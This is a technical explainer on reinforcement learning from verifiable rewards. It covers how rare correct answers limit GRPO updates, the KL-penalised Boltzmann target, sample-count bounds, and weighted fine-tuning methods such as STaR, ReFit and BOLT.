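# Coverage limits in reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards: what resampling can and cannot fix when correct answers are rare

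## Training on checkable answers, and why sampling limits it

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several answers to each problem, the program marks each one right or wrong, and a training algorithm changes the model to make the right answers more probable. Developers use RLVR mainly for mathematics and programming, where the program can check an answer against a known result or a set of test cases. People don't have to write worked solutions, but the model must get some answers right unaided, because the algorithm can reward only the answers the model samples.

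*Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for training language models after their initial pretraining, introduced the name "reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards". It kept the objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) but replaced the model that scores answers, which is trained on people's preferences, with a verification function. Much of the effort in RLHF goes into estimating human preferences, which are noisy. A verifier's scores contain little noise, but correct answers may be rare, which brings the problem closer to rare-event estimation, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) observe in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

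### The training loop

A completion is one full answer to a prompt, including the reasoning. A language model writes it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution that depends on everything before it. The probability of the whole completion is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so for every prompt the model defines a distribution over all possible completions, called its policy. The base model is the model before RLVR begins. The verifier is the automatic check, which normally returns a reward of 1 for a correct completion and 0 for an incorrect one.

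*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a large example of this loop, the training run that produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Each step used 512 completions, 16 for each of 32 questions. A program compared final answers to mathematics questions with the known answers and ran code against test cases. A second reward of equal weight went to completions that set out their reasoning in the required format. The algorithm then made completions that scored above the average for their question more likely and those that scored below it less likely, before moving on to new questions. In 10,400 steps, the model's average accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

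Generating answers, keeping the correct ones and training on them is called expert iteration, and it predates RLVR. *STaR* (2022) applied it to written reasoning. It fine-tuned a model on whichever of its own solutions reached the correct answer, then repeated the process with the improved model. Where the model failed, STaR supplied the answer and prompted for a justification. Sampling already limited this method, because the first round worked only if the starting model performed above chance. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, was too weak to get started even on arithmetic. Yes-or-no questions caused the opposite problem, because lucky guesses passed the check and added poor reasoning to the training data.

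### Pass rate, support and coverage

The pass rate p of a prompt is the true probability that one completion to it is correct. One completion fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent completions all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one correct completion among k is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A prompt with p = 0.05 has a pass@8 of about 34% and a pass@100 of about 99%.

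The value of p has to be estimated because it can't be observed directly. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which brought pass@k into use for code-writing models, showed that estimating p from a handful of completions and putting the estimate into the formula for pass@k gives values that are too low on average. The curve of pass@k against p rises steeply and then flattens, so an underestimate of p lowers the result more than an equal overestimate raises it. The paper instead draws n completions, with n at least k, counts the c correct ones and computes 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the chance that a random selection of k from the n completions contains a correct one. This method requires independent draws from the same model on the same prompt. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises evaluations that break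 this condition by treating the test cases of a single program as separate attempts.

The support of a policy is the set of completions to which it gives non-zero probability, and coverage is the total probability it gives to the correct ones. A language model itself rarely gives a completion a probability of exactly zero, because the function that turns the network's scores into token probabilities never returns zero. Exact zeros come from the sampling procedure. Some systems discard the least likely tokens before each draw, and a length cap rules out any completion that exceeds it. For most of its training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had a cap of 32,768 tokens, so a solution that needed 40,000 had probability zero. A zero-support prompt is one for which the sampling policy gives every correct completion probability zero. A prompt with p = 10⁻¹² doesn't meet this definition, but a training run on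 a realistic budget couldn't draw enough samples to distinguish it from one that does.

### From rewards to an update

DeepSeek-R1-Zero and many later models owe their training to group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The algorithm draws a group of G completions to one prompt and gives completion i an advantage, which compares its reward rᵢ with those of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

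The update raises the probability of completions with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others, in proportion to the size of the advantage. A correct completion, or hit, gets a larger advantage when hits are rarer in its group. In a group of eight sampled completions with one hit, the mean reward is 1/8 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the hit gets an advantage of +2.65 and each of the seven failures gets −0.38. With four hits, each hit gets +1 and each failure gets −1. With seven hits, each hit gets only +0.38 and the one failure gets −2.65.

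If all eight completions fail, every reward is 0, so the mean and every numerator are also 0. The standard deviation is 0 too, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero. All eight advantages are therefore 0, and the group contributes nothing to the reward-based part of the update. The same happens when all eight completions are correct.

The model's behaviour on that prompt can still change, since other prompts in the batch alter the same parameters. If the reward includes points for format, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's did, wrong completions can score differently, and the update then trains the model on format. Many versions of GRPO also include a penalty for departing from a reference model, which applies whether or not any completion was correct and carries no information about the answer. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty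 in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) isolated the penalty's effect with 190 problems on which a small mathematics model's 512 completions had been either all right or all wrong. The advantages vanished, and the penalty dominated the update.

If each completion is correct with probability p, the chance that a group of N contains both correct and incorrect completions is 1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N, an expression that Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026) use in *F-GRPO*. This chance is low for hard problems and small models. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) reports counts over the first 200 steps of training on about 40,000 mathematics problems, with groups of eight. Every completion failed in 61.5% of groups for a Qwen3 base model with 0.6 billion parameters, 47.4% for one with 1.7 billion and 30.1% for one with 4 billion. The share of groups in which every completion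 was correct rose with model size, from about 5% to 21%, so even the largest model learned from only about half of its groups.

A group in which every answer fails does not prove that the model cannot solve the prompt. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) followed 156 hard prompts through five training runs with groups of eight. On average, a hard prompt produced a mixed group on 2.14 steps per run, compared with 5.26 for an easy prompt. All 156 produced a mixed group in at least one run, so each had a non-zero pass rate at some point in training. Normalisation did not weaken these rare updates, because dividing by the standard deviation scaled them up by about 17% more than the updates for easy prompts. But 35 of the hard prompts produced mixed groups at least as often as the average learnable prompt and still improved slowly, so a shortage of correct answers cannot fully explain the slow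 improvement.

One common response is to discard the uninformative groups. *DAPO* (2025), a variant of GRPO from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, drops groups whose answers are all right or all wrong and keeps drawing new prompts until mixed groups fill the batch. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 42% to 50% when this step was added to DAPO's other changes. The filter makes better use of each batch, but it doesn't help find correct answers to the prompts it drops. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that when all prompts have the same group size, those with a low pass rate are the most likely to be dropped, which narrows training to problems of medium difficulty.

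### The penalised objective and its best policy

The penalty for departing from a reference model belongs to an objective that RLVR took over from RLHF:

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π is the policy in training and π_ref the reference policy, often a frozen earlier copy of the same model. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. To compute it, draw completions from π, take the logarithm of each one's probability under π divided by its probability under π_ref, and average. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree. It grows as π concentrates on completions that are improbable under the reference, and it is infinite if π gives any probability to a completion that has none under the reference. The coefficient β, or temperature, sets the price of moving away. (It has nothing to do with the decoding temperature,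 which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens.)

In RLHF the penalty keeps the policy from exploiting errors in the learned scorer. The developers of DAPO removed it, on the ground that a model learning long reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway. The penalised objective remains useful for analysis because its best policy has an exact formula, the Boltzmann target:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

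where x is the prompt, y a completion and r its reward. Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) under the reference, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to one. The name comes from statistical physics. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), control theorists had derived the same form by the mid-2000s, and language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives a proof in a few lines. For an arbitrary policy π, substituting the formula for π* into the divergence KL(π ‖ π*) and rearranging shows that the objective equals β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence is never negative, so the objective is largest when π equals π*.

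With a 0/1 reward the formula becomes very simple. The factor exp(r/β) is e^(1/β) for every correct completion and 1 for every incorrect one. The correct completions, which together had probability p, now have weight p·e^(1/β), while the incorrect ones keep their weight of 1 − p. Dividing by the total gives the new pass rate,

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (1 − p + p·e^(1/β)),

and dividing p′ by 1 − p′ leaves

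p′/(1 − p′) = e^(1/β) × p/(1 − p).

The Boltzmann target multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β), the same factor on every prompt. At β = 0.5 the factor is about 7.4, with these results:

| Pass rate under the reference policy | Chance of a hit in eight completions | Pass rate under the Boltzmann target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.6% | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 0.45 |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 0.069 |
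| 0.001 | 0.8% | 0.0073 |
| 0 | 0% | 0 |

A smaller β raises the target pass rate in every row but the last, where p = 0. There, the normaliser Z is 1 and the target equals the reference policy for any β. By Dymetman's figures, a target pass rate of 0.9 requires a β of about 0.45 when the reference starts at 0.5, and about 0.23 when it starts at 0.1. As *The Invisible Leash* (2025) notes, the probabilities of all correct completions grow by the same factor, so their proportions to one another don't change and any completion with zero probability stays at zero. Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, describe this as the first coverage limit: no choice of weights can recover completions outside the support of a fixed reference.

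DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training used β = 0.001. If we ignore GRPO's rescaling of rewards within each group, this multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^1000, a number with 435 digits. At such a temperature, the ideal policy would solve practically every prompt on which the reference had any realistic chance. Real training falls far short of that. A network may be unable to represent the ideal policy, and the algorithm has to estimate how to move towards it from a finite number of completions, which it can't do from a group where every completion fails.

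### Sampler, reference policy and learner

A single model can fill three roles in this process. The sampler generates the completions, the reference policy is the model the penalty is measured against and so determines the Boltzmann target, and the learner receives the updates. All three may be the base model at the first step, but they soon differ.

In the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, each round of generation produced 8,192 completions, enough for 16 training steps. The sampler stayed fixed during those steps while the learner was updated. The latest model replaced the sampler before each new round, but it replaced the reference policy, which anchors the penalty, only every 400 steps, so the sampler was refreshed 25 times for every reference reset. Other systems never reset the reference. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) describes one that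 keeps it frozen at the initial model while the sampler lags somewhat behind the learner. To account for the lag, GRPO multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the learner's probability for the completion to the sampler's, and it clips that ratio to limit the size of an update.

The gap is wider where completions take minutes and involve outside tools. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, considers systems in which many machines keep generating with the last version of the model they received. In these systems, the sampler and learner can differ even with identical parameters, because the software that generates text computes slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model. Zhang's method also uses the sampler as the reference policy.

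A correct completion with zero probability under the sampler never appears in the training data. If it has zero probability under the reference policy, it also has zero probability under the Boltzmann target, even if someone supplies it from outside. Refreshing the sampler can therefore make correct completions more frequent without changing the target, while resetting the reference policy changes the target but generates no new completions.

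Whenever p is above zero, drawing more completions will eventually produce a correct one, though the number needed rises as p falls. Sampling from a model that has already improved can reduce that number, and repeated rounds may compound the gain. Neither helps on a prompt where the sampler still gives every correct completion zero probability, and training can also lower an already small pass rate. The question is which of these failures can be fixed by drawing more samples or by sampling from an improved model, and which require information that the model's own samples do not contain.

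## How many samples a rare answer takes, and what zero hits prove

### The cost of a first hit

For a prompt with pass rate p, the chance that N independent completions all miss is (1 − p)^N. Because 1 − p is never larger than e^(−p), this chance is at most e^(−pN). Setting e^(−pN) equal to δ, the risk of failure we are willing to accept, and solving for N gives

N = ln(1/δ) / p.

If each completion is independently correct with probability p, then ln(1/δ)/p completions contain at least one hit with probability at least 1 − δ. A 95% chance of a hit takes about 3/p completions, and a 99% chance takes about 4.6/p. The first hit takes 1/p completions on average, but the wait varies widely. When p is small, there is still about a 37% chance of no hit after 1/p completions. A long run of failures doesn't bring the next hit any closer, because each draw is independent of the earlier ones.

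| Pass rate | Average completions to the first hit | Completions for a 95% chance of a hit | Completions for a 99% chance of a hit | Chance of a hit in a group of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 29 | 44 | 81% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 1.6% |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | about 3.0 million | about 4.6 million | 0.0016% |

The last row is out of reach for ordinary training. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's entire run used about 5.3 million completions across all its questions. More than half of them would have been needed for a 95% chance of at least one hit on a single prompt with p = 0.000001.

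Real training sets mix prompts with very different pass rates. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) summarise how much sampling a whole set needs by averaging 1/p over its prompts, where p is a prompt's pass rate. They call this average the coverage coefficient, C, and a smaller C means better coverage. C also limits the failure rate of Best-of-N, which draws N completions to each prompt and returns the one with the highest reward, without any training. With a 0/1 reward, Best-of-N fails only when all N completions are wrong. The probability of that is at most e^(−pN) for each prompt, which is less than 1/(pN), so the average failure rate over prompts is at most C/N. Drawing C/ε completions per prompt therefore keeps the average failure rate at or below ε.

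A few very hard prompts can dominate C. Suppose 99 prompts have p = 0.5 and one has p = 0.000001. The average pass rate is 49.5%, but C is about 10,000. Best-of-100 would fail on about 1% of these prompts, yet the limit C/N is 100, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. A single prompt with p = 0 makes C infinite. C also describes a fixed model, such as the base model that best-of-N samples from. In RLVR, the model changes during training, and its current pass rates determine how long the next hit takes.

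### Why pre-training puts answers within reach

Repeated sampling is practical only because pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text, gives many correct answers a workable probability. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains how this happens by comparing the model with the distribution its training text came from. The coverage profile at N is the probability that a response drawn from this data distribution is at least N times as likely there as under the model. For example, the profile at 1,000 is the chance of drawing a response that the model produces at most one-thousandth as often as the data source does.

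Chen and colleagues prove that Best-of-N works when the model has a good coverage profile and can't be relied on when it doesn't. The data must also contain correct answers often enough. If the data source answers correctly 10% of the time and the coverage profile at N/10 is ε, Best-of-N with about N samples has an error of about 10ε.

Pre-training minimises cross-entropy rather than the coverage profile itself. Apart from a constant, cross-entropy is the average logarithm of the same ratio. A few extreme values can make this average look bad, and it can improve while the number of badly covered responses grows. On a graph-reasoning task, Chen and colleagues found that the model's divergence from the data fell steadily during training while its coverage sometimes got worse. Longer sequences raised the final divergence in proportion to their length but left the final coverage unchanged.

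They use a biased coin to show why a large divergence need not matter. Suppose heads has a small probability h, and a training set of n tosses, where n is at most 1/h, contains only tails. The model that best fits these data gives heads a probability of zero, so its divergence from the true coin is infinite. But the model misses only heads, which make up a share h of all tosses, and h is at most 1/n. Their main theorem extends this idea to next-token prediction. As the training data grows, coverage improves faster than cross-entropy, without a penalty for longer sequences, and it improves faster still when N is large. The theorem assumes that some model in the class being trained matches the data distribution exactly.

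The coin also shows the limits of an average guarantee. The model covers almost every toss, but no amount of sampling will produce heads.

### True zeros and practical zeros

A neural language model avoids the coin model's exact zero, but the rules for sampling from it can reintroduce one. Top-k decoding keeps only the k most likely tokens at each step. Top-p decoding keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total, such as 0.95. Suppose the correct next token has a probability of 4% and the only alternative has 96%. Top-p decoding at 0.95 keeps only the alternative, so every solution that needs the correct token has probability zero. Without the cutoff, the model would choose the correct token once in 25 attempts on average.

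Rounding can create zeros too. In 32-bit arithmetic, a token's probability rounds to zero if its score is more than about 104 below the highest score. In 16-bit half precision, a gap of about 17 is enough.

Decoding settings can change the outcome of an experiment. Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) repeated a comparison between plain repeated sampling and a method that first suggests ideas to the model in *Beyond Repeated Sampling*. The original comparison had used a top-p of 0.5 and a temperature of 0.8 for repeated sampling. When they raised top-p to 0.95 and temperature to 1.0 for both methods, the advantage of suggesting ideas largely disappeared.

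Other correct answers have a non-zero probability that is too small for any practical sampling budget to find them. Suppose a solution needs 20 particular steps, and the model takes each one with probability 0.1 once it has taken those before it. If no other route leads to a correct answer, the pass rate is 0.1²⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. A hit then takes 10²⁰ completions on average, about 19 trillion times as many as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's whole training run used.

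Small improvements at each step would greatly increase the pass rate. If each step had probability 0.5, the pass rate would be about one in a million, and at 0.8 it would be about 1%. A better model can therefore turn a practical zero into an ordinary hard prompt, whereas removing the top-p zero in the earlier example only requires raising top-p.

### The effect of the token limit

A limit on length excludes long solutions and also lowers the pass rate of prompts that the model can solve in various lengths. Wachi, Kinoshita and colleagues (2026), in *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, describe this effect with the ratio

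ξ = H / E[T],

where H is the token limit and E[T] is the average number of tokens that the base model writes before it first reaches a correct solution. A problem that takes 16,000 tokens on average has a relative budget ξ of 0.5 under a limit of 8,000 tokens and 2 under a limit of 32,000.

As ξ approaches zero, fewer completions succeed, and the number of samples needed for learning grows without bound. Learning needs the fewest samples when ξ is near 1, where successes and failures are both common. When ξ is large, training remains stable but each round improves the model less. In experiments on reasoning benchmarks, Wachi and colleagues found the strongest learning signal and the best trained models at ξ between 1.5 and 2.0.

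A tight limit on completion length can therefore increase the number of tokens needed per hit. Suppose the chance of solving a problem within a fraction z of its average solution time is proportional to z³ when z is small. Halving the limit then divides the pass rate by eight. Each completion uses about half as many tokens, so a hit takes about four times as many tokens as before. On such a problem, longer completions are a better use of the same computing power than more completions.

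Wachi and colleagues' theory covers only problems for which E[T] is finite. This condition is strict, because the average is infinite if even 1% of completions would never reach the answer, however long they ran. The theory therefore explains how to spend a budget on solvable prompts but can't identify the unsolvable ones. Its reward also differs from the usual 0/1 check because it is higher for solutions that arrive earlier.

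### What a run of failures proves

A run of failures can't show that p is zero, but it does limit how large p is likely to be. If the pass rate were u, the chance of n failures in a row would be (1 − u)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for u gives the 95% upper confidence bound,

u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is close to 3/n when n is large. Eight failures, a typical GRPO group, give a bound of 0.31, so they barely constrain the pass rate. With 128 failures the bound is 0.023. *The Invisible Leash* gives the figure for 8,192 failures, about 0.00037. Even after that many attempts, the data are compatible with a model that succeeds once in about 2,700 tries.

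The 95% applies to the procedure, not to any particular prompt. A prompt whose pass rate is exactly at the bound has a 5% chance of producing no hits. Among 10,000 prompts with a pass rate of 0.023, about 500 would fail 128 times in a row and look unsolvable.

Labiad and colleagues measured this effect by drawing 128 completions per problem from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and setting aside 1,000 mathematics problems on which it had no hits. When they drew another 128 completions per problem with the same settings, the model solved 19.0% of these problems at least once. To check that this wasn't a lucky batch, they drew 1,280 more completions per problem and again estimated pass@128, getting 19.46%. Ten separate batches of 128 averaged 19.44%, with a standard deviation of 1.43 percentage points.

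The average pass rate on these problems was 0.23%. If every problem had that pass rate, 128 draws would solve about a quarter of them. The observed share was lower, which suggests that pass rates varied, with some problems well above the average and many close to zero. Some of the hits may also be grading errors. The same 32-billion-parameter model judged whether each answer matched the known solution, and wrongly accepting one answer in 500 could produce a pass rate about this high.

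The model also solved 11.3% of 1,382 problems from a second collection, Omni-MATH 2, after failing each one 128 times. Labiad and colleagues then tested five sizes of Qwen2.5 on a standard set of competition problems, listing for each model the problems it had failed 100 times. With 50 new samples per problem, the models solved between 11% and 18% of the problems on their lists.

These results raise the baseline for any method that aims to solve "impossible" problems. A method that solves 19% of the first set has only matched repeated sampling, even though the model scored zero on that set during selection. Which problems count as "impossible" also depends on the model. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a larger model from another developer, answered about 6% of the 1,000 problems correctly on a single attempt.

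### When a hit is a lucky guess

A verifier that checks only the final answer can't distinguish a solution from a correct guess. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that chose one at random would have a pass rate of 0.001 and a 98% chance of at least one hit in 4,096 completions. A rare hit on such a problem is therefore weak evidence that the model can solve it.

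Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues (2026), in *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation*, tested how well a completion's reasoning supports its answer. They collected completions to mathematics problems from two 30-billion-parameter reasoning models, cut each completion's reasoning after 90% of its length, and let the model finish it several times. When the original was a short, correct completion to a hard problem, the new endings were right only about 74% of the time. A failed ending shows that the first 90% of the reasoning, which GRPO would reward in full, did not guarantee a correct answer. It doesn't prove that the original answer was a guess, because the missing tenth may have contained a necessary step.

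The opposite error also occurred. Some wrong completions had reasoning from which the model often reached the correct answer, and GRPO would have made that reasoning less likely. Both errors were larger for short completions. Rewarding brevity is therefore risky, because the shortest correct completions are the most likely to be correct by chance.

Qian and colleagues turned the test into a training method. For each completion, they generate eight new endings and replace the original reward with the average reward of the endings. If a completion with a wrong answer still scores above its group's average, they replace its ending with one of the correct new ones. This roughly doubles the compute needed for generation. NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Nano scored 89.6% on AIME 2026 before this training, 91.5% after ordinary GRPO with 16 completions per prompt, and 95.4% after the new method. Better information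 about each completion helped more here than additional completions did, since GRPO with 128 completions per prompt reached only 91.9% with eight times the compute of ordinary GRPO.

In principle, the same procedure could extract a signal from a group in which every answer failed, because some of those answers might succeed with a different ending. The experiments don't test this on the hardest prompts, since Qian and colleagues removed every problem with a measured pass rate of 0% or 100% before training.

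### Dividing a budget among prompts

Most algorithms draw the same number of completions for every prompt. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, instead divide a fixed budget among prompts to reduce the variance of the update. They analyse Dr. GRPO and RLOO, two close relatives of GRPO. If rewards are uncorrelated with the size of each completion's effect on the parameters, the variance that a prompt contributes is proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5 and zero at p = 0 and p = 1. For RLOO with n completions, it is proportional to p(1 − p)/(n − 1), so the total variance is smallest when n − 1 is proportional to the square root of p(1 − p).

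Their method, VIP, needs an estimate of p before it draws any completions. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates a prompt's success rate from those observed on similar prompts, and updates the estimates after every batch. It then calculates how many completions to draw for each prompt, with at least three and no more than a set maximum. The extra computation added about 1% to training time.

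With an average budget of eight completions per prompt, VIP raised pass@32 on AIME 2024 from 18.3% to 30.6% for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with RLOO. The 7-billion-parameter model's pass@32 rose from 53% to 58% on AIME 2024 but fell from 45% to 34% on AIME 2025.

VIP makes updates less noisy, but it doesn't search for rare answers. Leaving aside the minimum and maximum, it gives a prompt with p = 0.001 about one sixteenth as many completions as a prompt with p = 0.5, although the harder prompt needs 500 times as many on average to find a hit. The harder prompt has low variance because nearly all its groups fail and produce the same update of zero. Giving such prompts more completions involves a trade-off, because the 3,000 completions that would probably find a hit at p = 0.001 would produce about 300 hits at p = 0.1.

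Another approach is to discard groups in which every completion gets the same reward, as DAPO does. Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *No Prompt Left Behind*, found that these groups made up between about 30% and 99% of each batch in two training runs. At 99%, the trainer has to generate about 100 groups for each one it keeps, and generation already took about half the time of a training step. On a fixed generation budget, a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters scored 12.1% on AIME 2024 with the filter, compared with 28.3% for GRPO without it. With the same number of updates as unfiltered GRPO, the filtered run reached 27.1%, but it needed roughly three to five times as many completions.

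Choosing prompts before generating answers avoids much of this waste. *LEEPS* (2026) selects prompts that are likely to give mixed groups and generates no completions to do so. It also keeps trying prompts whose usefulness is uncertain, which matters because a prompt the model fails on today may become solvable as the model improves.

Le and colleagues argue for training on the uniform groups as well. Their method, RL-ZVP, rewards every completion in an all-correct group and penalises every completion in an all-fail group. The penalty varies by token and depends on entropy, which measures how uncertain the model was when it chose the token. It is proportional to the highest token entropy in the completion minus the entropy at that token. Confident choices are therefore penalised most and the most uncertain choice is not penalised, which is meant to keep alternative lines of reasoning open.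 With the same number of completions as GRPO, RL-ZVP raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy by about 5 percentage points on average across six mathematics benchmarks.

*Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) later reported much smaller gains from RL-ZVP. Adding it to a GRPO system that also replays earlier prompts raised scores by only 0.1 to 0.3 points on Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters. LENS, which penalises wrong answers more heavily when the model is confident in them, also scored close to GRPO. The different models and training systems may explain part of the gap, and RL-ZVP's original gains came from all-correct groups as well as all-fail ones.

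*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* reports that, in models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the share of batches without a useful gradient strongly predicts when training will stall. Its remedy adds artificial rewards to groups whose completions all received the same reward, so that the advantages are no longer zero. This reduced advantage collapse by 58% to 63% compared with GRPO. But an artificial reward doesn't supply a correct completion, so in an all-fail group it can only change how strongly the update pushes against the failures.

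Penalizing wrong answers is a slow way to find a rare correct one. If training eliminated wrong completions that together held half of the model's probability, and the probability of every other completion grew in proportion, a pass rate of one in a million would rise to two in a million. Penalties help more when the model has only a few plausible answers and the correct one is among them.

Changing how the model samples can have a larger effect. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) raises the decoding temperature on prompts that no longer give a signal, and reports better average and majority-vote accuracy on mathematics benchmarks. A higher temperature shifts probability from likely tokens to unlikely ones. This helps when an answer depends on a few improbable steps, but it can lower the pass rate when the answer needs a long chain of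 steps that the model already gets right.

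## Training on one fixed set of samples

Generating completions is often the slowest part of RLVR, so some methods do it only once. They draw a fixed number of completions for every prompt, score them, and fine-tune the model on the stored set. *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5* (2026) uses this approach for mathematical reasoning. It argues that fixed data make training more stable and let developers compare loss functions and learning rates on the same set. It also concedes that the best examples in the set generally limit the trained model's performance.

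The result of training on a fixed set depends on which completions the set contains and how much weight each one gets. Shu and colleagues analyse both effects and propose a method called BOLT (Boltzmann-Targeted SFT). Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts a model to make a set of example completions more probable.

### What weighted fine-tuning fits

Weighted fine-tuning multiplies each example's contribution to the loss by a weight w(x, y), which is never negative. If the examples come from a sampler q, the loss on a prompt x is the average, over completions y drawn from q, of

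−w(x, y) × log π(y | x).

Tripling a completion's weight changes this average in the same way as making the sampler produce it three times as often. The best policy therefore depends only on the product of sampler and weight:

fitted policy(y | x) = q(y | x) × w(x, y) / w̄(x),

where w̄(x) is the prompt's average weight. Shu and colleagues prove this by rewriting the loss as w̄(x) × KL(fitted policy ‖ π) plus a term that doesn't depend on π. The divergence is zero only when the model equals the fitted policy. The factor w̄(x) sets how much the prompt counts relative to other prompts, but it doesn't change the best policy for that prompt.

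To reach the Boltzmann target π*, the weight must be proportional to π*/q. For samples from the reference policy, this ratio is

w(x, y) = exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Any other weights on reference samples lead to a different policy, unless they differ only by a constant factor for each prompt. BOLT estimates Z(x) by averaging exp(r/β) over the prompt's stored completions. It computes all the weights in advance, then fine-tunes for several passes (epochs) through the data.

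Suppose a prompt has a pass rate of 0.01 under the reference policy, and we want to raise it to 0.9. The odds must rise from 1/99 to 9, a factor of 891, which requires a β of about 0.147. Z is then 9.9, so each hit gets a weight of 90 and each failure a weight of about 0.1. Hits make up 1% of the samples on average but carry 90% of the weight.

### Filtering and raw rewards

Several older methods use the same loss with simpler weights. *STaR* gives every correct completion a weight of 1 and discards the rest. It also changes the sampler, because the model is given the answer as a hint for some completions. Many later variants draw several completions per prompt and omit the hints, according to *AdaSTaR* (2025). ReST keeps completions that score above a threshold, and ReFit uses the reward as the weight.

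| Method | Sampler | Weight | Policy it fits | Target pass rate in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | The model, with hints after failures | 1 if correct, otherwise 0 | The sampler's correct completions | 1 |
| ReST | The current model | 1 if the reward reaches the threshold, otherwise 0 | The sampler's completions above the threshold | 1 |
| ReFit | The policy that generated the stored data | r | Sampler × reward | 1 |
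| BOLT | The reference policy | exp(r/β)/Z | The Boltzmann target | 0.9 |

With a 0/1 reward, STaR, ReST and ReFit give the same weights, so they would fit the same policy to the same samples. With graded rewards, their weights differ. For two completions with rewards of 0.8 and 0.4, ReST gives both the same weight if both reach the threshold, ReFit gives the first twice the weight of the second, and BOLT at β = 0.147 gives it about 15 times the weight.

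A policy that always succeeds earns more reward than one that succeeds 90% of the time, but it also moves further from the reference. By Dymetman's identity, fitting a policy other than π* lowers the penalised objective by β × KL(fitted policy ‖ π*), even with unlimited data. In the example, filtering lowers it by 0.147 × log(1/0.9), or about 0.016. This loss is small and matters only to a developer who wants the penalty.

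Filtering and raw rewards also have justifications that don't involve the penalty. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) derives a version of ReST from expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical method that alternates between reweighting samples and refitting a model. *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues, 2025) introduces ReFit, a method for training models to ask clarifying questions. The new policy's expected reward equals the average of u × r over the stored data, where r is a completion's reward and u is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Since u is always at least 1 + log u, replacing u with 1 + log u gives a lower bound on the expected reward. Maximising this bound is the same as fine-tuning with r as the weight.

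The bound equals the expected reward when the new and old policies are the same, so any policy that raises the bound also raises the expected reward. Mukherjee and colleagues expect the bound to become loose when u is large, as it would be on hard prompts. Raising the pass rate from 0.01 to 0.9 makes correct completions 90 times as likely, so u is 90, but 1 + log u is only 5.5.

ReFit and BOLT also differ in how much each prompt counts. With a 0/1 reward, ReFit's average weight on a prompt equals the pass rate, so a prompt with p = 0.01 counts one-hundredth as much as one the model always solves. BOLT's weights average 1 on every prompt.

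### When the samples come from another policy

BOLT's weights are correct only for samples from the reference policy. For any other sampler q, they need an extra factor of π_ref/q. Without it, training fits q × exp(r/β) instead of π_ref × exp(r/β).

Lin, Zou and colleagues dealt with this problem in *Learning When to Think* (2026). They wanted a model to answer easy questions about images directly and reason at length about hard ones, so they collected short answers from one policy and long answers from another. Their reference was an equal mixture of the two policies, but 70% of the stored answers were short. They therefore multiplied the weights of short answers by 0.5/0.7, or 0.71, and those of long answers by 0.5/0.3, or 1.67. An exact correction would require both policies' probabilities for every answer. The simpler correction worked almost as well because the two policies rarely produced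 each other's style of answer. The logarithms of the exact and simplified corrections had a correlation of 0.99.

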